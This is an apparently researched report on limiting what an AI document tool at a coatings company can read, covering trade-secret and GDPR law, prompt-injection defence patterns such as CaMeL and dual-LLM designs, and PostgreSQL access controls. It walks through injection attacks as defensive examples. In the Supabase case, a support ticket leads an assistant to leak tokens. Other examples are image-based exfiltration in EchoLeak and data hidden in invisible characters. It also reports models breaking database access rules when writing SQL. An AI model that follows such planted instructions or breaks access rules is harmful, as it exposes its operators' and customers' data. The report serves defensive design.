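If a company sues someone for taking a formula, its own precautions become part of the case. The *United States Code* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021) defines a trade secret broadly enough to include formulas, designs and processes. But the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means.

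Courts don't require secrecy measures to be perfect. Cahill's *AI and the Erosion of Intellectual Property Protections* (2026), a law firm's review, explains that they should be proportionate to the value of the information and the circumstances. Typical measures include need-to-know access, confidentiality markings and nondisclosure agreements. In a 1991 case about the manufacturer Rockwell, Judge Posner stressed that such measures are also evidence that the information is secret and that its owner values it. A dated specification with named owners and a list of never-leave fields would be good evidence of both. But the list would be embarrassing if the company had marked its formulas secret and then let a service account read all of them.

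Sending a trade secret to a vendor doesn't by itself end its legal protection. Cahill describes the prevailing view as requiring adequate confidentiality terms for the disclosure. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a plaintiff without a lawyer accused OpenAI of taking frameworks she had developed using ChatGPT. The court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had shared the material voluntarily and hadn't alleged taking any reasonable measures to protect it. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls this the first decision to address the issue directly.

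The case is a weak precedent for a company with a negotiated contract. IPWatchdog considers it an open question whether an enterprise licence counts as a reasonable measure. It sees legal support for this, since the licence resembles a nondisclosure agreement, but thinks a licence alone is unlikely to be enough. Courts would probably also ask which employees had access and what the company allowed them to enter. Law firms have an interest in making clients worry about this, and they are extrapolating from one ChatGPT user to a company's service account, but the inference seems reasonable. Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* already lists least privilege among the measures that protect a secret.

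The EU's test is similar. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943*, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been subject to "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. Winston & Strawn, another law firm, notes that the directive doesn't list these steps, so a company has to show that it actively identified and protected its secrets.

### Personal data

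Formulas aren't personal data, but the customer records the tool connects to contain names, phone numbers and whatever salespeople have written about their contacts. For these records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to legally requiring a data specification. Article 5 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with this principle, called data minimisation. The principle sets no fixed cap on volume, according to Thomas Helbing's *Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, so compliance depends on being able to say what each field is for. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Helbing's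 *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*.

Article 25 of the European Union's regulation applies the same idea to default settings, which must limit processing to the personal data that each specific purpose requires. The limit covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it stores them and who can access them. The sales manager's token falls well short of this requirement, because a proposal needs only one customer's company name, contact and address.

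The EU is negotiating amendments to GDPR. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states had agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, but that talks with the European Parliament had not begun.

### When nobody can foresee what the tool will need

People who build these tools often object that a specification defeats the purpose, because an AI model's appeal is that it can handle unusual requests, and nobody can list in advance the fields those requests will need. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes a hypothetical company in a hurry that considers limiting its AI tool's database access and decides against it. A week after launch, an intern claims to be a board member preparing for a meeting,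 and the tool lists the company's acquisition targets.

The objection has less force for a proposal tool than for a general assistant, and the company doesn't have to predict every need. It can start with the 14 fields, refuse everything else and record what it refused. ZwillGen similarly suggests blocking new data by default until someone approves it case by case. A missing field is also easier to notice than an unnecessary one, because a salesperson will see the gap in the draft and complain, whereas the tool works normally with an extra field and nobody reports it.

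The system should log each refused request with the field, the document type, the time and the person who made it. Suppose that 60 of a week's 1,000 proposals lead to refused requests for a coating's minimum application temperature. The field's owner reviews a few, finds that customers in cold places often ask for this temperature, and adds it as a fifteenth field. This raises the number of exposed values from 35,000 to 37,500. Requests for raw-material proportions should still be refused, however many there are, and someone should investigate their source. Hidden text in a customer's specification can also trigger refused requests, so frequency alone doesn't establish a need.

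If the model is given only the names of permitted fields, it may never request any others, so an empty log doesn't show that the document has all the data it needs. Salespeople therefore need a simple way to report missing data. The template should also leave a visible blank where a value is absent, because a model that isn't given a drying time, for example, may well invent a plausible one.

If the company is slow to approve sensible requests, employees may work around the controls. IPWatchdog argues that blanket bans on AI encourage employees to work around them, and that those who use personal accounts may accept terms that let the vendor train on the company's data. A salesperson who has waited three weeks for one harmless field might paste the entire record into a chatbot at home. The company should answer requests within a day or two, and can let a one-off exception expire when the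 proposal that needed it is finished.

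## Producing documents without giving the model database access

The coatings company should ask whether the model needs a live connection at all before it settles for restricting the document tool's account to the 14 fields on its list. In the pilot, the model chooses which records to fetch and reads whatever comes back. It doesn't need to do either for a proposal, because the salesperson has already named the three products and an ordinary program can look them up.

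### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the model can read | Freshness | Effort | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes placeholders and ordinary code fills in the values | Field names only | Current | A template and some checks for each document type | The wording doesn't suit the value |
| A scheduled job pushes an approved extract to a separate store | 35,000 values | Up to a day old | One job and one extra store | The copy goes stale or slowly grows |
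| An output-only portal takes a form and returns a finished document | At most the 42 values for one proposal | Current | The most, since the company has to build a small application | Data leaks through the form or the file |
| The model queries live data | Everything its account can read | Current | The least at first | Hostile text influences the queries |

The model writes a sentence with a placeholder, such as "MX-410 is touch dry in {drying_time} at 20°C", and ordinary code fills in the value from the database. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests something similar for comparing job candidates. One model writes a summary with blanks and a small program to calculate what goes in them. Other models, which have no tools, read the CVs and supply the figures.

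A model that never receives a drying time can't misquote it but could still make one up, so the code should reject any draft that contains a number outside a placeholder, apart from product codes and the names of standards. The code should also refuse placeholders for fields outside the data specification, because a placeholder such as {resin_proportion} is in effect a request for data. The main drawback is that a model without the values can't tell whether to call a coating "fast-drying". The company can have code work out a few such labels and pass them to the model.

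A scheduled extract suits documents that repeat the same facts, such as datasheets. Each night, a job inside the company's network copies the 14 fields for the 2,500 released products to a separate store, and the document tool reads only that store. The core database doesn't have to accept connections from the tool, and a thief with the tool's credential gets 35,000 values instead of 4.8 million. However, if the laboratory withdraws a product during the day, the tool will keep offering it until the next run, unless the withdrawal triggers an extra one. Extracts also grow as people ask for more columns, so the job should stop if it finds a field that isn't in the specification or a product that isn't released. The job's account can read the core database, so it needs a row in the inventory.

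Live queries are the most flexible option, but they can also go wrong in the most ways. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists five risks when a model's output influences access to structured company data. The model may invent parts of the database's structure, join tables wrongly or confuse identifiers. The result may include data that the user has no right to see, or it may cover only part of the data without any warning. Missing data is particularly bad in a document because readers may not notice it. If a report finds no salt-spray failures because the query covered only one of two laboratories, it looks just like a correct report.

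The records can also contain hostile text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who plants instructions in a SQL database, and the customers' emails in the coatings company's records could contain them too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that the model write the query and the code that processes the results, but never see the results. Hostile records then can't influence the model, but it also can't check whether the data answers the question. The model can still write a query that retrieves too much data.

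A live connection makes sense when nobody can list the necessary data in advance, for example when a manager wants a report on why sales fell in one region. The coatings company can list the data its proposals need, so it can produce them by combining a portal with placeholders.

### A portal for proposals

"Output-only portal" is a descriptive phrase and not a standard. It means an arrangement in which users or outside tools receive finished documents but can't query the source data. A vendor who uses the phrase hasn't promised anything in particular, so a buyer has to ask what happens behind the form. At the coatings company, it could work like this:

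1. The salesperson signs in, picks the customer and three released products from menus, and uploads the customer's specification.
2. A model with no tools and no company data reads the specification and fills in four boxes: the surface (one of six), the environment (one of five), the salt-spray duration (one of four) and the area in whole square metres. Ordinary code rejects anything else.
3. Ordinary code looks up 14 fields for each of the three products.
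4. A second model receives the menu choices, the four requirements, the names of the placeholders and a few labels such as "passes the salt-spray test". It writes the text.
5. Code checks the draft and fills in the values.
6. A separate rendering service, which has no database credential and no network access, turns the draft into a PDF.
7. The salesperson reads the PDF next to a list of the values it contains, then releases it. Until then, the portal won't send it to anyone outside the company.

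The model that reads the customer's text has no database access. Separate code does the lookups and never acts on the customer's wording, and the model that writes the proposal sees neither the specification nor the database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the term "context minimization" for removing text that a later step doesn't need. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

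The resulting document is less personal. If paragraph 14 of the specification contains an unusual question about repainting over rust, the portal won't address it and the salesperson will have to answer by hand. A company that wins work by answering such questions well may find this annoying, though it could add a fifth box for the most common ones.

Reviewing a finished proposal is also more practical than approving individual lookups. It means 200 decisions a day instead of 600, and each salesperson reviews a document they asked for and would presumably read anyway. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike when someone sees only one action, and that the difference appears later. Their system therefore holds back an agent's doubtful actions until just before they would become irreversible. For a proposal,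 that is when the salesperson sends it.

### Leaks through the form

People tend eventually to add an "additional instructions" box to a form with fixed choices. If the model that reads the box can also choose which fields to fetch, the fixed choices no longer limit what data it retrieves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine someone asking a restaurant-booking assistant for a table for six and, "as part of my dietary preferences", a list of all the allergies that previous customers recorded. A filter that checks whether a request is about bookings may well pass this one, because it accepts or rejects the whole message and part of the message is legitimate.

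There is some evidence that vague requests make attacks easier. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tasks in a standard test by how much the user left for outside text to decide. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a stock attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the text determine the action, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time on the two kinds of task where the user named the action. These rates are still high, so precise requests help but can't be the only defence.

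The coatings company can keep the text box if no model reads what the salesperson types there. Code can copy the text word for word into the proposal as a covering note. The list of fields is set in the code, so nothing typed in the box can change it.

Repeated requests are harder to prevent because each one is legitimate. At three products per proposal, 834 proposals would cover all 2,500 released products, and the company drafts that many in just over four days. A cap on the total number of requests would therefore be useless. But if 20 salespeople share the work equally, each looks up 30 products a day and would need 84 working days to get through the catalogue, even without repeating a product. The portal can count the different products each person requests in a month and flag anyone far above the usual number.

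Someone copying the data slowly would stay under any such limit, and several people could pool their documents. The company should therefore choose the 14 fields so that it could tolerate someone collecting all 35,000 values. Prices need particular care because, if the portal calculates each price from costs and quantity, someone who requests quotes for many quantities can work out much of the calculation. Taking prices from a published list with a few quantity steps avoids this.

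### Leaks through the finished file

A file can contain more than its reader sees. The *Checklist* from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns about invisible text, metadata, embedded files, comments and tracked changes. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* describes hiding rows, columns or worksheets as an ineffective way to protect data, and recommends checking whether a file is larger than its contents would suggest. According to MLex's *UK businesses receive privacy guidance on secure document disclosure* (2025), the ICO suggested that breaches such as the Ministry of Defence's leak of Afghans' personal data had prompted the guidance.

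At the coatings company, a chart would be an easy way to make this mistake. If someone pastes a coverage graph from a spreadsheet into the proposal template, the whole spreadsheet comes with it, including the formulas. Every customer who receives a proposal then receives the company's confidential data too.

The portal should build each file from an empty template and insert only approved text and flat images. After rendering, a program can extract all the text from the PDF and compare it with the draft that passed the checks. Any extra words, comments or attachments should block the release. So should unexpected characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can have a model encode sensitive data in non-printing characters. Even a careful reviewer might miss those, so the salesperson's approval can't replace this check.

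Links and remote images can send data out when someone opens the file, as in EchoLeak, where an image's address carried the data. The portal should store its images inside the file and allow only links that its own code wrote. It should apply both rules before rendering, because the rendering software may load an image long before anyone opens the document. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-57535* (2026), a notice from Croatia's cyber-emergency team, describes a product in which text passed to the PDF renderer could include image tags. The renderer downloaded the images, which revealed information about the server and possibly let an attacker send requests inside the local network.

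In server-side request forgery, an attacker who can't reach an internal address gets a server inside the network to request it. Gotenberg, a service that produces PDFs, had a serious flaw of this kind. Before version 8.32.0, anyone who could reach one of its functions could point that function at an internal address and receive the response as a PDF, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42595* (2026). Operators could add a list of forbidden addresses, but attackers could bypass it with a redirect. A separate flaw, fixed in version 8.34.0, let a specially made office document load outside resources and some local files during conversion, according to *CVE-2026-55229* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. OSV's *CVE-2026-49359* records a similar problem in PhpWeasyPrint, which would download an attachment from any address it received and embed the contents in the PDF.

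This kind of flaw could let the renderer bypass the portal. If the formulation database has an internal web page that answers any request from within the network, the renderer could fetch a formula from it without a credential and print it. The company should install the fixes and also block all network connections from the renderer, which needs only the text and images that the portal gives it. Blocking all connections is safer than listing forbidden addresses, as the Gotenberg redirects showed.

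### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

The portal applies a principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider common to all sound designs of this kind. Once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that do this to varying degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use at the coatings company |
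|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Sorting requests into proposals and datasheets |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Looking up three products, then building a file |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Checking which customer emails contain orders |
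| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Reading a customer's specification |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on outside data | Preparing reports whose steps vary |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the request before the model writes the answer | Writing proposals without the customer's text |

Fixing the plan first prevents hostile text from adding a tool call, but the text can still change what goes into the planned calls. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can rewrite the message. The coatings company doesn't need a model to make the plan, because every proposal involves the same steps, which a programmer can write once.

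In the dual-LLM pattern, the model that reads outside text is called the quarantined model. Its answers should be typed values, which come from a restricted set, such as a whole number or one item from a list. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested the two parts of this idea, structured messages and separate agents, individually and together, using 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. When messages only had to follow a structured format, 14.18% of the attacks (about 92) still worked. Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts, without requiring that format, reduced this to 0.31% (about two). With both measures, none worked. Separation was much more effective than the format requirement, though the attacks were a fixed set and a determined attacker might do better.

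A typed value can still be false. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that an injection against a fixed plan cannot add calls but can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. At the coatings company, a hostile specification could cause the wrong salt-spray duration to be filled in, leading to a poor proposal. The attacker would gain little, since anyone could get the same proposal by openly writing that duration in the specification.

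The protection is much weaker if the quarantined model is allowed to return free text, particularly if the model also has access to secrets that it could include. In another of the paper's examples, the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply, and the plan sends the reply. The portal therefore gives no company data to the model that reads specifications.

### CaMeL

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) identified a gap in the pattern and presented a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and explains it with the paper's example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model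 finds the address, but an attacker who has tampered with the notes can supply a different one. The assistant then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL has a planning model, which sees only the user's request, write a short program in a restricted version of Python. If the coatings company wanted its tool to email proposals automatically, the program might be:

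```python
spec = read_specification()
address = quarantined_model("Find the contact's email address", spec)
proposal = build_proposal(["MX-410", "MX-420", "MX-430"])
send_email(to=address, attachment=proposal)
```

Separate, ordinary software called the interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. "Sources" record where a value came from, and "readers" record who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their sources, so the interpreter can trace the address to the customer's specification.

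Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call. The coatings company could write a policy that allows emails only to addresses from its own customer records. This would block emails to an address from the specification, however convincing the address looked. If a raw-material proportion had entered the proposal, the proposal's list of readers wouldn't include the customer, and a second policy could block the file from being sent.

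Willison likes that this doesn't rely on a second AI model to detect attacks, and he sees a benefit for privacy. The planning model never sees the data that the tools return, and the quarantined model's job is easier, so a company could run a small model for it on its own computers. The vendor that hosts the planning model would then receive the user's request but no records.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

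Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, while attackers plant text in what it reads. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark, though not prompt injection in general. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the two attacks recorded as successful in the designers' own tests. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment according to a document that an attacker had changed. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, which the benchmark wrongly counted as a successful attack.

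Later tests confirm that CaMeL protects against attacks, but it leaves many ordinary tasks undone. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 629 attacks, and none succeeded. That version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing system that the paper introduces. When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 ordinary tasks, about half as many as with its policies switched off. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences against attacks that adapt to the defence and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

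Some of this loss may be temporary. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that many of CaMeL's runs were safe but left the user's task incomplete. The results depended partly on how reliably the underlying model wrote programs that CaMeL could run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which seems likely.

The policies cause another part of the loss, which better models won't remove. Garby and colleagues attribute the drop in completed banking tasks to rules so strict that they make many tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, so a policy that blocks untrusted account numbers will block the payment.

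A proposal tool should lose much less, because its actions depend little on outside text. The products come from a menu and the recipient from the customer records. AgentDojo doesn't test this kind of work, so the company would have to measure the loss on its own proposals. The tool may not need the tags at all. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack required a tool call that the user's task would never include. A fixed plan generally stops those attacks without any tracking. One exception occurred when a user asked CaMeL, with its policies off, to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker access to all the tools again.

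### Gaps in the tracking, and newer designs

It is difficult to track completely where values came from. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a formula contains a certain resin. If the resin is absent, the program never changes the note, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret, although anyone who reads "no" learns that the resin is absent. Garby and colleagues found this gap and another in the way CaMeL retries failed programs. Each refusal can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and unlimited retries can reveal the rest. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also shows that secret information can leak when tags follow data but ignore which branch of a program ran. The coatings portal avoids these problems for its formulas because its programs never have them.

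False values can also make a program take the wrong one of the branches its author intended. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click through websites in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. In one attack they describe, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. A company should therefore check that every branch of a plan is acceptable, even if a false value selects it.

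Several systems from 2026 are meant to improve on CaMeL. CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It could enforce a rule such as "no proposal is sent before a salesperson releases it" on every path through the program, whereas CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. When a plan fails the check, CaMeLoT sends the planning model an explanation and a request to repair the plan.

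*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) doesn't let the planner repair a rejected plan, because a planner that keeps trying might eventually get an unsafe plan accepted. SPA also protects information that an agent saves for later. If an agent stores a hostile invoice on Monday, the planning model sees only a description of it on Tuesday, and the invoice's contents keep their untrusted label.

Garby and colleagues built an agent on software whose security guarantees they proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their agent can mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable, so a reviewer can see the exceptions. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks involved a payment instruction in a file the user had told the agent to follow.

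KAIROS, from Hempel and colleagues, takes a different approach and doesn't fix a plan. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and applies the company's policy to every file change and network request, with a model or a person deciding the doubtful cases. Hempel and colleagues report that defences with fixed plans complete almost no work on open-ended tasks. The results on AgentDojo show the trade-off, although the tests used different models and settings, so small differences mean little:

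| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as rerun in *SecureClaw* | 0% | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| CaMeL, as rerun by Garby and colleagues (banking only) | 0% | 38% | About double with policies off |
| SPA, from Girrens and Wang | 0% | 29% | 53% without its flow controls |
| KAIROS, from Hempel and colleagues | 2.7% | 85% | 83% with no defence |

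KAIROS may be the best choice for a general assistant, but Hempel and colleagues exclude harm that an agent causes through the text of its response alone. With a document tool, that text is a large part of the risk. For example, a formula in a technical appendix does harm when the customer reads it.

A company can't easily buy most of this yet. The security company Sophos found no production-grade implementation of CaMeL, and its *Inside the lethal trifecta* lists widely used agent products, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Agent, that hadn't adopted these patterns. The coatings company can still build its portal, because menus, typed values, a fixed program and a renderer without network access require only ordinary software engineering.

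## Restricting what the database will return

The portal's lookup code, like any document tool that queries live data, needs an account on the core database. In the pilot, that account can read all 40,000 formulation records. The database can enforce much tighter limits on every query, whether a programmer or a model wrote it.

### A separate account and a view

In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the first two limits take a few lines:

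```sql
CREATE ROLE proposal_tool LOGIN;
CREATE VIEW proposal_products WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT product_code, drying_time, coverage, pack_sizes,
         width_bucket(salt_spray_hours, ARRAY[240, 480, 720, 1000])
           AS salt_spray_band
         -- and the other nine fields
  FROM formulations
  WHERE status = 'released';
GRANT SELECT ON proposal_products TO proposal_tool;
```

The first line creates an account for this tool alone. The account can't read a table until somebody grants it permission, unless the company has opened that table to everyone. The next command creates a view, a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. PostgreSQL reruns the stored query each time the view is used, so the tool gets current data. The `SELECT` lines list the 14 fields from the data specification. One line uses `width_bucket` to turn the exact salt-spray result into one of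 the five permitted bands, numbered 0 to 4. `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` leaves out the 37,500 unreleased records. The last line lets the account read the view.

The view reduces the number of values the account can read from 4.8 million to 35,000. PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that a view doesn't pick up columns added to the table later, so new columns won't increase that number.

PostgreSQL normally chooses the order in which it applies a query's conditions, so a cleverly written condition in the tool's query could run before the view's own condition and reveal values from unreleased records. The `security_barrier` option prevents this by making PostgreSQL apply the view's condition first.

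The last line grants only `SELECT` because simple views like this one are writable. If the programmer had typed `GRANT ALL`, the tool could have changed formulation records through the view without any permission on the table. Some systems prevent changes in other ways. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a list of statements such as insert, update and drop, while *SQL Query Engine* (2026) puts the connection into read-only mode. Read-only mode is better than the filter because nobody has to think of every dangerous statement. However, a program connected to PostgreSQL can switch that mode off, whereas it can't give itself a permission that its account lacks.

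Read-only access protects records from changes but not from copying, which is the greater danger to a formula. *SQL Query Engine* also returns at most 50 rows per query by default, mainly to save memory. A tool could still read all 40,000 records in 800 queries.

The tool needs no permission on the formulation table because PostgreSQL checks the view owner's permissions by default. A carelessly written view can therefore show its readers anything its owner can read.

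### Row-level security for customer records

The tool also needs one customer's name, contact and address for each proposal, and in the pilot it gets them with the sales manager's token. Here the permitted rows depend on which salesperson is asking. Row-level security, a database rule that limits which records a given account can see, can handle this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, company_name, contact_name, address, salesperson)
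  ON customers TO proposal_tool;
CREATE POLICY own_customers ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO proposal_tool
  USING (salesperson = current_setting('app.salesperson'));
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

The first command lets the account read five columns. The second creates a rule for that account's reads, and its `USING` line allows only rows whose salesperson matches a name the application has set. The last command turns on row-level security for the whole table. PostgreSQL then hides every row that no policy allows, so the customer table could suddenly appear empty to the invoicing program unless that program has its own policy.

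When several policies apply to a query, PostgreSQL normally allows a row if any one of them permits it. Later adding a policy that shows the tool every customer in a salesperson's region therefore widens access. Only a policy marked `RESTRICTIVE` narrows it.

The simplest example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* compares a column with `current_user`, the database account in use. This works if every salesperson has one. The document tool uses `proposal_tool` for everybody, so the application has to supply the name of the signed-in salesperson with each lookup:

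```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.salesperson = 'j.moreno';
SELECT company_name, contact_name, address
  FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 1187;
COMMIT;
```

`BEGIN` and `COMMIT` mark the start and end of a transaction, a group of commands the database handles together. `SET LOCAL` sets the name for that transaction only. This matters because many companies use a pooler, a program that keeps a few database connections open and shares them among users. If the application sets the name for a whole connection, the next salesperson to use that connection may see the previous salesperson's customers. Citus Data's *PgBouncer Connection Pooler for Postgres Now Supports More Session Vars* (2024) shows two clients overwriting each other's settings this way. Version 1.20 of PgBouncer, a popular pooler, tracks more settings, but PgBouncer's feature table still lists ordinary `SET` commands as never working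 when users share connections between transactions.

Superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row rules. A table's owner does too, unless the owner turns on `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. A view can accidentally let other accounts bypass the rules as well. If the owner of the customer table also creates a view of it, PostgreSQL applies the owner's row rules to everyone who reads the view, which usually means no rules. Setting `security_invoker` on the view makes PostgreSQL use the reader's rules, but the reader then needs permission on the table too.

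Row rules normally hide records without warning, which is a problem for a nightly extract that is supposed to be complete. Turning off PostgreSQL's `row_security` setting helps because the database then returns an error instead of a filtered result, without bypassing the rules.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers, along with MCP software that connects AI assistants to them. In 2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated that an attacker could get private data out of such a database despite its row-level security. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant uses an account called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. One ticket comes from an attacker and contains instructions to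 read a private table of access tokens and copy its contents into the ticket. The model follows the instructions, and the attacker can then read the tokens in the ticket.

Willison notes that most attacks like this depend on a user combining several connections. In this case, a single connection supplied the private data, the hostile text and a means of sending the data out.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that nobody had reported a real customer losing data this way. It also said that its MCP software doesn't bypass row-level security, although the software may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. That is accurate but not very comforting, because those row-level rules didn't apply to the account the assistant was using.

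Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to spot hostile text. It concedes that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice now is never to connect AI agents directly to production data, and to use test databases or anonymized data instead.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. Willison points out that this would have stopped the attacker from getting the data out, because the attack did so by writing to the database. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode. Data can also get out without a database write, as in EchoLeak, which sent it through an image in the assistant's answer.

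The coatings company can't write proposals from test data, but it can keep its tool away from most production data. If hostile text took over the tool's queries, `proposal_tool` could read 14 fields on released products but couldn't write to the database. Customer records are less safe because a model that can write any SQL can use a `SET` command to switch to another salesperson's name and read that person's customer records.

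### Stored queries with named parameters

The company can close this gap by not accepting SQL from the model at all. A programmer writes the query once, and the model supplies only a value:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION get_product(wanted_code text)
  RETURNS SETOF proposal_products
  LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
BEGIN ATOMIC
  SELECT * FROM proposal_products WHERE product_code = wanted_code;
END;
REVOKE SELECT ON proposal_products FROM proposal_tool;
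REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION get_product FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION get_product TO proposal_tool;
```

The first line names the query and its one text parameter. The second line makes it return rows with the same 14 fields as the view. `SECURITY DEFINER` runs the query with its owner's rights, so the tool no longer needs permission on the view. The query is between `BEGIN ATOMIC` and `END`. The first `REVOKE` removes the tool's direct access to the view. The second removes the right to run the function, which PostgreSQL gives every account by default, and the final line gives that right back to `proposal_tool`.

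The account can now look up a product by its exact code, but it can't list the codes, sort products or combine tables. If someone puts database commands into `wanted_code`, PostgreSQL compares them with the product codes and finds no match. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends parameterized queries as a defence against SQL injection, along with read-only execution and checks on the output.

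A customer lookup can work the same way, but the model must not fill in the salesperson's name. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool* strongly recommends supplying such values through parameters invisible to the model.

Some products fall between one fixed query and free-form SQL. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language tools* describes a tool called `read_records`, in which the model chooses the fields, filters and sort order, and ordinary software builds the SQL and applies field and row permissions. Those permissions still need to be set carefully. A simplified setup example that Microsoft (2026) published in April gives anonymous callers every permission on a customer table, which would be dangerous to copy outside a demonstration.

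### Letting the model write SQL

In March, Microsoft (2026) called model-written SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". Microsoft sells an alternative and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but independent tests also suggest that models do not reliably follow access rules.

Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, added access rules to three existing sets of database questions. A model invented plausible job roles and permissions for 53 databases, and at least three of four human reviewers had to approve each set. This produced 21,502 combinations of question and role. The tested models received the question and the role's permissions, then had to write a permitted query or refuse. The violation rate is the share of all cases in which a model broke the rules. The question sets get harder from left to right:

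| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b, a specialist in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

About 65% of the BIRD cases required a refusal, so the Snowflake model refused almost nothing. Newer models outperform all four and would probably break fewer rules, but database permissions don't depend on the model.

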